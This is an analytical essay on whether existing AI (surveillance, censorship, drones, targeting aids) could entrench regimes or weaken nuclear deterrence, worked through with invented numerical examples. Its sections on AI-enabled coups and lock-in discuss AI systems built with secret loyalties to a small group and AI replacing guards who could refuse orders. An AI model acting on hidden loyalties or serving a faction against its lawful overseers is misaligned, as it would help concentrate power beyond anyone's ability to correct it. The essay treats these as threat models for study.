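# Authoritarian entrenchment and military instability from AI that already exists

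## What the question is and what a plateau would change

Governments and armies already use AI to watch people, censor what they read, fly weapons and pick targets. Most writing about catastrophic risk from AI concerns far more capable systems. Researchers call AI transformative if it changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and sub-transformative if it falls below that level, as the systems governments already run do. The question is whether sub-transformative AI could cause a catastrophe by itself, either by keeping a regime in power for decades or longer, or by making war between nuclear states more likely.

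A plateau is a lasting halt in the growth of AI capability, during which governments and companies can still build, buy and combine existing systems. It would remove the danger if the danger depends on better AI, but much of the danger would remain if more of the existing AI is enough to cause it.

### The four technologies

Surveillance systems match faces, number plates, phone records and online activity against lists of people the authorities want to find. Police in China use them on the largest scale, and forces in Britain, India and many other countries have them too. Censorship software scans posts and images for forbidden content and hides or deletes it. Chinese social media companies run it because the state punishes them for what their users publish. Autonomous drones fly part or all of a mission without a pilot, and Russia and Ukraine use drones whose software steers the last stretch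 when jamming cuts the radio link. Decision-support systems sort information and propose targets or actions to a human who decides, and the American and Israeli armed forces use them in war.

Digital repression means the use of surveillance, censorship, shutdowns or online manipulation to control political opponents. Some of it, such as cutting off the internet, requires no AI. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody launches it. Many drones marketed as autonomous do not meet this definition, because a pilot picks the target and the software only does the final steering. With decision-support systems, a human makes the decision, at least formally. How much the human contributes depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. An officer who approves a long list of targets in a hurry may contribute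 very little judgement of their own.

None of this requires general intelligence. Police can use a face-matching program that can do nothing else.

### Two routes to catastrophe

One route is concentrated power that nobody can remove. Rulers usually lose power through a coup, an uprising, a split among their own officials or a defeat in war. Surveillance and censorship most directly affect uprisings, because they help police find the organisers early. They may also affect coups because of the loyalty problem, which is a ruler's dependence on soldiers, police and officials who may refuse orders or seize power. Camera networks may reduce that dependence, but the people who run them can still refuse orders. Entrenchment means that a ruler or ruling group becomes much harder to remove, though not impossible. Lock-in is a far stronger claim, that an arrangement of power will almost certainly last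 for centuries or longer.

The other route is war between nuclear states. They deter each other largely through second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. As long as both sides have it and know that the other does, a crisis between them is likely to have crisis stability, meaning neither side gains by striking first. AI might disturb that by helping one side find the other's hidden missiles and submarines, or by giving leaders fast but wrong advice. War could also start with a smaller incident, if an autonomous weapon or a bad target recommendation kills the wrong people and the other side retaliates.

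On either route the outcomes differ enormously in size, and it helps to fix three levels.

| Level | Concentrated power | War |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Police use these systems to jail, silence or kill people who would otherwise have stayed free | Soldiers or civilians die because software chose, or helped to choose, the wrong target |
| Entrenchment or a major war | A ruling group becomes much harder to remove | Nuclear states fight each other on a large scale, perhaps without using nuclear weapons |
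| Lock-in or a civilisation-scale catastrophe | The arrangement of power will almost certainly last for centuries | A nuclear exchange kills a large share of humanity or wrecks the institutions that keep the rest alive |

Each level needs its own evidence. A study that found fewer protests in cities with more cameras would bear on serious harm. Showing entrenchment would also require evidence that regimes with more cameras last longer, which depends on how often protests bring down regimes. Even an entrenched regime may not be locked in. The Soviet Union had an enormous secret police and lasted almost seventy years before it dissolved.

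The war route also consists of separate steps. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir a year later, but the fighting ended without a nuclear strike. One case proves little, but it shows that a war between nuclear powers does not have to become a nuclear war. The chance that AI brings about a civilisation-scale war is the chance that it brings about a major war, multiplied by the chance that such a war grows into a nuclear exchange of that size. Battlefield evidence can help a little in estimating the first chance, but hardly at all in estimating the second.

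### Why a plateau might leave the risk in place

Many people expect a plateau to close both routes because the best-known arguments for catastrophe start from AI that does not exist yet. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in an interview for TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), warned of catastrophe if humanity uses current methods to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI far smarter than all humans. His argument does not apply if no one builds superintelligence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) makes the policy version of the argument, that general intelligence looks remote, so policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms.

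Brookings also saw reason for relative calm about existing systems, because they work in particular domains and the consequences stay "limited in scope" even when they go badly wrong. That fits one of its own examples, a program that learned to collect points in a boat race by going in circles, but it fits a program that advises a general about a missile launch much less well. How far the damage spreads depends on what people connect the system to, and they can connect a narrow program to nuclear weapons.

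Brookings also reassures readers that AI systems are tools that do what their developers and users tell them. This is no comfort on the power route, where the worry is a ruler whose AI obeys. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of an AI takeover are overblown, but TVW quotes him calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because people will get their information through AI.

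A plateau would stop AI capability from growing, but states could still buy, produce and integrate existing systems. A state without face recognition could buy it. Factories could keep making drones, and a weapon that matters little in hundreds may matter a great deal in hundreds of thousands. Integration is the least visible of the three, but a ministry that links its camera feeds to phone records and bank accounts can do things it could not do before, even if no program in the system has improved.

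Some evidence suggests that this spread can be fast. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. In a later issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe an experiment with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Working offline in a sandbox, the model studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but that had not yet reached users, and used them to build working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. A user who visited the resulting web page would have given the attacker files from their computer. The researchers could not do the same with Chrome. Attacks of this kind used to take a lot of time and expertise, or special access to the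 most advanced models. A security service could use the same method to read a dissident's files, and a halt at the leading laboratories would not remove models that had already been downloaded.

A plateau could shrink the risk without removing it. Prices might fall more slowly, because some of the decline comes from the same research that raises capability. Dissidents would have time to learn which phones and routes are safe, and armies would have time to learn to jam and deceive drones. If current systems cannot already replace most of a ruler's soldiers, a plateau would also rule out machines that could. How much the risk would shrink depends on which steps of each route to entrenchment or instability need capability that nobody has yet.

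### Is a plateau under way?

The plateau is a hypothesis, and the measurements available at the end of 2026 are evidence against it. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch found that the record score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Among models without that feature, the rate was 6 points a year.

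Progress on the index is uneven. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached about 162 in June 2026 and no model beat it all summer, which might have looked like the start of a plateau. Then in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a new record, which Epoch now scores at 169. Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November with 174, as Bogaart and colleagues report. From its September data, Epoch AI had projected a record of about 168 for that week, with a 90% range from roughly 164 to 174, so the new model scored at the top of the range. Bogaart and colleagues note that this is one data point, but GPT-6.2 Astra had matched that score by 19 November, according to Zvi's weekly AI newsletter (*AI #195*).

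In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared four measures of AI progress and found that progress had sped up on three of them with the arrival of reasoning models. Those three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where laboratories can train models easily because a computer can check the answers. The fourth gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Progress on it was steady, which is not a plateau but is a reason to doubt that everything is accelerating. None of the four measures how well software recognises a face in a crowd or a tank under camouflage netting. Language models could stall while drones keep improving, or the reverse.

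The inputs are also still growing, though more slowly than before. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

People who expect a plateau often cite a survey in AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025. Brookings reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general intelligence. The survey had 475 respondents, and according to The Decoder, two thirds came from academia and about half from North America. Fewer than 475 people may have answered the questions on general intelligence, because respondents could choose which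 themes to answer. Only 36% answered the theme in another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the questions on general intelligence drew a similar share, the 76% is a share of about 170 people.

The larger difficulty is that the AAAI survey asked whether scaling would reach general intelligence. Someone can believe it never will and still expect better models every year. Brookings cited the survey only to show that many researchers doubt the current approach can reach general intelligence. Its claim that progress had slowed rested on other evidence, such as diminishing returns from larger training runs and the modest gains of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Brookings made that claim in July 2025, when the record on Epoch's index was below 148. The record has since risen by more than 26 points.

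Later surveys look different, though nobody has repeated the same question on a comparable sample. The closest is one by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52.4% said that general intelligence needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% that current methods suffice and 26.2% that they might. The doubters are still a majority, but a much smaller one than the 76% in AAAI's survey. That drop may mean little, given the small sample and different wording.

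Question wording alone can change such answers greatly. In September 2026 AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers since 2016, published the answers that 1,580 of them gave in December 2024. The survey was published after AAAI's, but its answers are no more recent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, whereas those surveyed in 2016 said 2061. When asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, the 2024 respondents said 2098. That is 56 years later than their first answer, a difference about three times the 19-year shift between the 2016 and 2024 surveys. The response rate was 10%, and AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading companies are under-represented.

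Forecasters who must first define general intelligence tend to predict later dates for it. LEAP, an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median forecast of 2050 for AI that outperforms top experts in 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts this with the annual *State of AI Report*, which predicted general intelligence for 2027 without defining it. The 2050 forecast does not imply a plateau, because capability could keep improving until then.

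A plateau, meaning a lasting halt in AI progress, would require both scaling and its alternatives to fail. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and described well-funded researchers, including some who left the leading companies, trying other designs in case it does.

Capability could also stop growing because people decide that it should. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that by early December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published a second essay on pacing the most advanced AI, with a five-part proposal for legislation. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that in the Cybernews survey nearly 40% wanted slower development of the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary suspension. Proposals of this kind target the largest models, so they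 would not stop a police force from continuing to buy cameras.

### Whether the systems of late 2026 are still sub-transformative

People dispute this, partly because they mean different things by the terms they use. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% said that general intelligence already exists, defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, observes that the meaning of the term has slipped since it left technical papers. General intelligence refers to what a system can do, while transformative AI refers to effects on society, which can come much later. Steam engines, for example, pumped water out of mines for decades before they changed how most people lived.

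The AI systems of late 2026 have not met the definition used here, which requires change on the scale of the industrial revolution, though the margin may be thin. Those who think the threshold is close or already passed can point to the autumn's news. Zvi's *AI #196* reported on 26 November that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859. A week later, eight large technology companies and the US government were urging a rapid change of encryption methods after advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. But even Zvi, who is about as alarmed as anyone, thinks AI that can do all remote work or overthrow governments is still in the future, and that it might or might not arrive within a year.

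This dispute has little bearing on the four technologies, since police were matching faces and armies were flying armed drones well before any of these models existed. It matters more for which capabilities a plateau would leave in place. If progress stopped now, security services would have a cheap, downloadable program that can break into a browser on its own, which they would not have had if progress had stopped in 2023.

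## Theory: can these tools keep a regime in power?

An autocrat who wants to stay in power has to find out who opposes him, stop those people from acting together, and keep his own forces loyal. Surveillance mainly helps him find opponents, and censorship mainly helps him stop them from coordinating. Neither solves the loyalty problem, and many autocrats have fallen because their soldiers and police stopped obeying.

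### Finding opponents

People who live under a dictator hide what they think, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. A shopkeeper who hates the government keeps the leader's portrait in his window because a neighbour might report him if he took it down. The ruler sees the portraits but cannot tell which shopkeepers support him.

Secret police used to rely on staff and informants. East Germany's Stasi had about 90,000 full-time employees and even more informants in a country of about 16 million people. Cameras, phone records and software that reads messages can replace much of that labour. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), which compares AI systems in six countries, draws on earlier research to argue that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, although it did not create authoritarian methods.

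An invented example illustrates how much labour the software saves. Suppose 10,000 people in a country of 10 million organise opposition. The security service runs a classifier, a program that sorts people into organisers and everyone else, on the whole population's phone and camera records. The program identifies 90% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Organisers | Everyone else | Total |
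|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 99,900 | 108,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 9,890,100 | 9,891,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

The program classifies 99% of people correctly, yet only 8% of those it flags are organisers, because innocent people far outnumber organisers. A court that cared about innocence could not use such a list, but a regime might be quite satisfied with it, since picking names at random would find only one organiser in a thousand. Most of the harm from the mistakes falls on the innocent people on the list, not on the regime. The regime also doesn't have to arrest anybody. It can refuse a passport, telephone an employer or send an officer round for a talk, and people who had never thought of organising anything may then be too frightened to start.

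The list still takes work to check. If an officer needs ten hours for each file, 108,900 files take about 1.1 million hours, or a year's work for about 600 officers. Checking the whole population this way would take about 56,000 officers. So the software saves a lot of desk work, but it saves much less if the regime wants to be thorough. Following one suspect day and night takes perhaps ten officers, so following everybody on the list would take more than a million.

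Even after a plateau, the service could shorten the list by linking systems it already has. If it ran a second classifier, with the same error rates but different data, on the 108,900 names, 9,099 would remain, and 89% of them would be organisers. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely. For example, a man whose brother is an organiser will look suspicious both in his phone records and on camera. If the second classifier wrongly flagged half of the innocent people on the list, about 58,000 names would remain, and only 14% of them would be organisers.

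Someone also has to choose how suspicious a person must look before the program flags them. If the threshold is low, the regime punishes many innocent people and provokes a backlash, and if it is high, the regime misses real threats. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that rulers swing between the two, tightening control and then abruptly loosening it. Its main example is China. In the invented country, a higher threshold might wrongly flag only 0.1% of innocent people and catch half of the organisers. The list would shrink to about 15,000 names, which some 80 officers could check in a year, but it would miss 5,000 organisers.

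How much either mistake harms the regime depends on what the people angered or overlooked can do. The regime can ignore 99,900 wrongly suspected people if they stay at home and complain to their families, but not if they all protest on the same day.

### Keeping opponents apart

Most people will join a protest only if enough others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much can depend on one person. Imagine a hundred people in a square. One will riot whatever the others do, another will join once one person is rioting, another once two are, and so on up to somebody who joins only when all the rest have. All hundred end up rioting. But if the person who would have joined after one rioter needs to see two, nobody follows the first rioter.

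Police can stop such a chain at its start if they know whom to visit the night before. Censors can stop it by hiding the news that somebody has thrown a stone. Both methods take very little force and leave almost everybody as angry as before. Martin Beraja and colleagues found evidence of such an effect when they studied facial recognition and protest in China. Granovetter's model also implies that quiet streets are weak evidence that a regime is safe, because a calm crowd and a rioting crowd can differ by one person.

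Regimes kept opponents apart long before AI. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* describes how China's Communist Party regulates and represses organised religion, unions and other associations, and how other autocrats stir up divisions between groups to keep them from uniting. A union is useful to an opposition because its members already know and trust one another. A regime that has already broken up such groups gains less from software that detects conspiracies, because there are fewer to find.

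Watching organisers also fails when protests don't need organising. A sudden rise in the price of bread or a plainly stolen election gives millions of people the same reason to protest at the same time, and they can guess that others will too. Censors can slow the spread of news, but they can't hide a price that people see in their own shop. The regime then needs people who will confront the crowd.

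### Keeping the guards loyal

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi had watched the city's opposition for years and could identify many of its members. Thousands of armed police and militiamen stood ready, but they let the marchers pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In August 1991 hardliners including the head of the KGB tried to seize power in Moscow. Officers of the KGB's special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the attempt collapsed within three days.

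The loyalty problem is worst with the force a ruler needs to crush uprisings, because that force is also strong enough to remove him. Rulers manage this by paying the guards well, promoting relatives, and setting up several forces that watch one another. They also share power with the elite and balance its factions, a strategy that recurs in the research Sania and colleagues review. These measures cost money and require the ruler to give up some power, and they can still fail.

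Surveillance helps a little against coups, because a ruler who can read his generals' messages and track their phones makes it harder for them to plot. But he depends on whoever reads the messages. When Stalin died in 1953, his colleagues feared Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, so much that they had army officers arrest him within four months. Software reduces the number of people who read the messages, and so the number who might turn on the ruler, but each of them knows more.

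The larger effect of surveillance is probably indirect. If police pick up fifty people at home, the ruler never has to order soldiers to fire on a crowd of fifty thousand, so he never finds out whether they would obey. Surveillance makes such orders rarer, but it does not change how soldiers respond to them, and it does nothing to stop a general from using his tanks to seize power.

Machines that replaced soldiers and police would not refuse to attack a crowd because their relatives were in it. People could still stop the repression by refusing to take part, but the number needed would change. In a force of 50,000 riot police, a few thousand refusals might be enough. If machines did the work, the people whose refusal mattered would be operators, mechanics, programmers and whoever held the command codes. Today's armed drones still need crews, and searching flats and guarding prisoners still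 takes people, so a state could replace only some of its guards with existing machines. Doing so would also make the people with the codes more dangerous to the ruler than any ordinary colonel.

### From a safe year to a safe century

Another invented example can help show how much safer these tools would have to make a regime for it to last. If a regime has the same chance *p* of falling every year, the chance that it lasts a century is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰.

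| Yearly chance of falling | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 300 years | Years until the odds of having fallen are even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | Less than 0.001% | 17 |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 693 |

A drop in the yearly chance of falling from 4% to 1% is entrenchment. People who would probably have outlived the regime now probably will not, but the regime is still more likely than not to fall within a century. Even at 0.1% a year, it has about one chance in four of falling within three centuries, so it is not locked in. If "almost certainly" means a 95% chance of lasting 300 years, the yearly chance of falling has to be below about one in 5,800. A regime that starts at 4% has to divide its yearly chance of falling by four to reach 1%, and by more than two hundred to reach lock-in.

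The source of the 4% risk also matters. Suppose 1 point comes from uprisings, 2.5 points from coups or splits at the top, and 0.5 points from defeat in war. Surveillance that made uprisings impossible would leave a yearly risk of 3% and a 5% chance of lasting a century. If the ruler also prevented coups and splits, the chance would be 61%. These shares are made up, but it is realistic to make insiders a bigger danger than uprisings. The political scientist Milan Svolik found in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) that coups removed about two thirds of the 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. But many of those coups replaced the dictator and kept the regime, so his count exaggerates the danger to regimes.

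A regime's risk of falling varies over time and jumps when a ruler dies, a war goes badly or the money runs out. Ten years at an annual risk of 4% give a one-in-three chance of falling. A regime that is almost perfectly safe for 290 years but has one such decade therefore does not meet the standard for lock-in. Anyone who claims that existing tools could lock in a regime has to explain why no such decade will come.

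### Caplan on succession

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks which technologies could make totalitarian rule permanent. By totalitarian he means regimes that try to remake human beings, such as Stalin's, Hitler's and Mao's. He separates these from ordinary authoritarian governments, which have been much more durable. He starts from how the totalitarian regimes ended. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and then successors less willing to kill people relaxed the system.

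Caplan concludes that succession limits totalitarian regimes more than revolt does. Party leaders see that people in the outside world are richer and happier, so sooner or later one who has lost faith reaches the top. The regime can shut out the world, as North Korea has done, but then it stops learning and falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals.

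Caplan expects surveillance to make dissent easier to root out, but he thinks it "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer", since totalitarian regimes were already very stable while their leaders believed in them. He worries instead about brain scans that detect private doubts, genetic screening, and drugs that keep a leader alive, which would deal with doubters inside the party or remove the need for successors. None of these is AI, and a plateau in AI might not delay them much. Existing AI could do a weak version of the brain scan by reading everything an official writes, but at least on Caplan's account, that would not have saved the Soviet Union. The Politburo could have considered only hardliners, but it chose Mikhail Gorbachev because its members did not make holding on to power their top priority.

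Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last a thousand more. He repeated the figure in a post on Econlib (2008), adding that such a government is probably more likely than most people think. His estimate would be 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall and 25% if it fell to one, so nearly all of his 5% comes from political unification. He admits that these figures involve guesswork. Nick Bostrom suggested to him that a breakthrough in AI might let one country subjugate the rest, but Caplan thought it highly implausible that any country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough.

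Caplan acknowledges that his evidence is thin, because there were few totalitarian regimes and the Soviet bloc's collapse counts as roughly one data point. A bigger difficulty is that he counts a regime as ended once it stops being totalitarian, as China's did when Deng Xiaoping took over after Mao. But the Communist Party kept power and still has it. If the question is whether a ruling group becomes harder to remove, that succession was a success for the regime. Caplan's argument doesn't rule out that surveillance could entrench a party like this, which can change its policies and let its people trade and travel.

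### What lock-in would take

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed argument that an arrangement of power could last almost indefinitely. It is about AI that can do the relevant work at least as well as people, and it goes one by one through the reasons institutions change.

An institution's founders die, and their successors understand the founding texts differently. Digital minds need not age, and an institution could store exact copies of one in many places, compare them regularly and replace any that had changed. If the rules did not cover a new situation, officials could start up an old copy and ask it what the founders meant. AI systems could replace all human guards, who can rebel. The institution would also need to be strong enough that no outside rival could overthrow it, for example because most of the world's economic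 and military powers had agreed to set it up. The three researchers argue that, under those conditions, it could pursue the same goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions, though they do not claim that this is likely.

A language model is a file, so a regime could already train one to apply official doctrine, copy it exactly and run the same file in fifty years. But the model would have no information about events after its training, and people would have decades to learn how to evade its censorship. It also could not command an army or run a ministry, so people would still carry out its rulings and could ignore them. Replacing those people would take AI that nobody has, so the argument for lock-in fails if AI stops improving.

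If AI progress plateaus and later resumes, a regime that used existing tools to stay in power for thirty extra years might still be there, and it could then use the better AI to lock itself in. This worry does not apply if the plateau is permanent.

### Coups with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about how a small group could take power rather than how rulers keep it. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, discussed the paper in an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

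Their argument rests on the loyalty problem. Anyone who seizes power today needs many people to help, or at least to stand aside, and those people can refuse. Advanced AI could do their work instead, and the paper describes three ways it could end up serving a few individuals. Leaders could deploy AI systems loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could build secret loyalties into the systems. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is better than human experts at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

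Some of these conditions can be met without better AI. Programmers can already hide instructions in software, and a defence ministry could order drones that only the president's office can control. According to the paper, plotters have sometimes succeeded with only a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed in barracks, so a coup would not require machines that can replace a whole army. With existing drones, a few hundred operators might do what once took several thousand soldiers. The plotters would still have to persuade everyone else that they had won, and keep the country running afterwards with officials who might not come to work. The premise that does need advanced AI is that machines can replace those officials and most of the soldiers.

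*Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that existing models such as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is strong at hacking, let fewer people with less expertise attack important digital infrastructure. It adds that a small group that causes disruption at the right moment may not need overwhelming force. The argument seems right about disruption but is less convincing about taking power, since a group that has switched off the electricity still needs people to obey it. The post also predicts that these abilities will spread to competing and eventually open models. If they do, the ruler's security service and his enemies will both have them, and no small group will have the exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors.

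These tools could therefore either protect or endanger a sitting ruler. Drones that obey him protect him from his army, but anyone else who gets the command codes can remove him with far less help than a coup used to take.

### Do these tools mislead the ruler?

The argument so far assumes that the tools give the ruler roughly accurate information. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that they may do the opposite. Democracies learn whether their policies work, however imperfectly, from elections, newspapers and protests. Autocracies suppress these, so their rulers often have a poor idea of what is going on. Machine learning may not fill this gap, because officials choose what the software measures and collect the data it learns from, and they know what the leader wants to see. If police train a program on arrest records, it will point them to the kinds of people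 they already arrest. The program then learns from the additional arrests, and in an autocracy nobody can safely point out the error.

Their examples mostly concern bad data, not AI. Officials in Wuhan hid the first COVID cases from Beijing. Xi Jinping praised his campaign against rural poverty as a victory for big data and AI, and later acknowledged that officials had moved people out of their homes into city apartments to improve the figures. Online complaints show a ruler where local officials are failing, so censorship can deprive him of information, and software that deletes complaints faster hides them from him sooner.

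The political scientist Eddie Yang applies the same reasoning to censorship software in *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*. The software learns from what people write, and frightened people write less of what they think, so the more a regime represses, the less it can learn about its opponents from its data. Yang tested this on censorship data from a Chinese social media company and found that the software became less accurate as repression grew. Adding more data of the same kind did not solve the problem.

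This affects the invented classifier too. Its 90% detection rate would come from a test on organisers the police had already caught. Suppose half of the country's organisers behave like those people, and the rest look like everybody else, perhaps because they are more careful. The program might then catch 4,500 organisers instead of 9,000, while the security service still believed it caught nine in ten.

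A University of Chicago working paper, *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, describes a mechanism that does not require software. In its model, repression protects a dictator now but gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, makes worse decisions, and has to repress more. Surveillance could speed up this cycle if it makes repression easier, although this goes beyond the model's results.

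The bluntest of several good replies is Caplan's, though he was writing years earlier about planned economies. He said the Soviet and Maoist systems "were most stable when their performance was worst". Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and he still ruled until he died. A ruler can be badly wrong about grain harvests and public opinion and stay in power, as long as he is right about who might remove him.

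The kind of data also matters, because people can fake an opinion much more easily than they can fake where they were. A camera that matches faces to identity cards works about as well in a city where people are afraid to speak as in a free one, and phone records show who called whom even if nobody mentioned politics. Careful opponents will leave their phones at home, which hinders the police but also makes it harder for the opponents to coordinate. Yang's argument is therefore stronger for software that judges what people mean than for software that tracks where they go.

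Regimes can also get better data. They can tolerate some criticism to learn from it, and Farrell and colleagues mention a 2013 study that attributed China's slowness in deleting complaints to the leadership finding them useful. Yang found that material from freer countries, where people write more openly, improved the censorship software. Farrell and colleagues also concede that pervasive surveillance could work in the short term. Their claim is about slow decay, but nobody has shown how slow it is, and a regime that decays over sixty years is still entrenched by any ordinary standard.

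The argument weakens claims of lock-in more, because those claims have to hold for centuries. Over that time a regime would need to correct its mistakes, and one that has silenced everyone who could point them out depends on luck. Mistakes are most likely to be fatal in war. Farrell and colleagues trace Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine to false beliefs about Ukrainian morale and his own army's strength. Caplan's example is Hitler, who faced no serious opposition at home and ensured his defeat by declaring war on the United States.

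## Theory: can these tools weaken nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence can restrain even a badly informed ruler, as long as he believes his enemy could still retaliate after a first strike. AI might weaken that belief by helping one side find the other's missiles and submarines. It might also leave leaders less time to decide, give them false warnings, or guide conventional attacks on nuclear forces and the systems that command them.

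### Why surviving weapons matter

Missile silos cannot move, so once missiles became accurate enough, an attacker could hope to destroy silos before the missiles inside were launched. The United States, Russia and China therefore put many warheads on submarines, and Russia and China also put missiles on lorries that patrol large areas.

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) draws on three workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, held in 2017 for specialists in AI and in nuclear weapons. Geist and Lohn separate the danger of a surprise attack in calm times from the danger of escalation in a crisis, and the remedies conflict. A threat of huge, automatic retaliation is the best protection against a surprise attack, but they call it "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis, when leaders move forces to send signals and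 may misread each other.

Better targeting can erode crisis stability by reducing the retaliation a country would face if it struck first. Suppose a country would suffer 100 units of damage if its enemy struck first, and 95 from retaliation if it struck first itself. The expected damage from waiting is 100 multiplied by the probability that the enemy is about to attack, so a leader who cared only about damage would strike only if he was more than 95% sure that an attack was coming. If better targeting cut the damage from retaliation to 40, he would strike once he was more than 40% sure. The enemy can work this out, so it has more reason to fear him and to strike early itself, which in turn gives him more reason to fear it. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

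### Forty launchers

A hypothetical country keeps its nuclear weapons on 40 mobile launchers, with one missile each. Its enemy tries to find and destroy all of them at once, and each launcher's chance of surviving does not depend on what happens to the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 2 | 13% |
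| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | 96% |

If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each of 40 single-missile launchers, four missiles will survive on average. They could destroy four cities, so the attacker would have to be desperate to strike. At 99%, he still has a one-in-three chance of losing at least one city, but retaliation has gone from nearly certain to unlikely. Missile defence lowers the risk further. If it can shoot down half of the surviving missiles, a 90% chance against each launcher protects the attacker as well as a 95% chance would without defences, and the chance that no missile gets through rises from 1.5% to 13%.

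Assuming that each launcher's survival is independent of the others' favors the defender. If an attacker finds all 40 launchers with one satellite network and one recognition program, the attacks tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the tracking system works on nine days out of ten, and on those days the attacker destroys each launcher with a probability of 99%. On the tenth day, cloud or new camouflage defeats the system, and the probability drops to 9%. The overall probability is still 90%, and four launchers still survive on average. But the chance that none survives is now 60%, about forty times as high as it would be if the launchers' survival were independent.

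The attack also becomes more likely to fail completely, because on one day in ten about 36 launchers survive. That risk might deter an attacker who couldn't tell good days from bad ones, but an attacker who could would wait for a good day. The defender can't see the attacker's screens, so it doesn't know which kind of day it is.

A second kind of force helps the defender a lot if the attacker needs a different method to find it. If the country also had one submarine at sea, and the attacker had a 10% chance of sinking it, even the 67% in the table would fall to about 7%.

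### Finding missiles on land

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to spot it, tell it apart from other lorries and decoys, track it, and get a weapon there before it moves. In the late 1980s, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment was already using the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into targeting plans for bombers that would hunt Soviet mobile missiles.

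Software is now far better at recognising things in images, but it needs examples to learn from. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, report an argument that armies will continue to struggle to collect enough reliable images of other countries' launchers.

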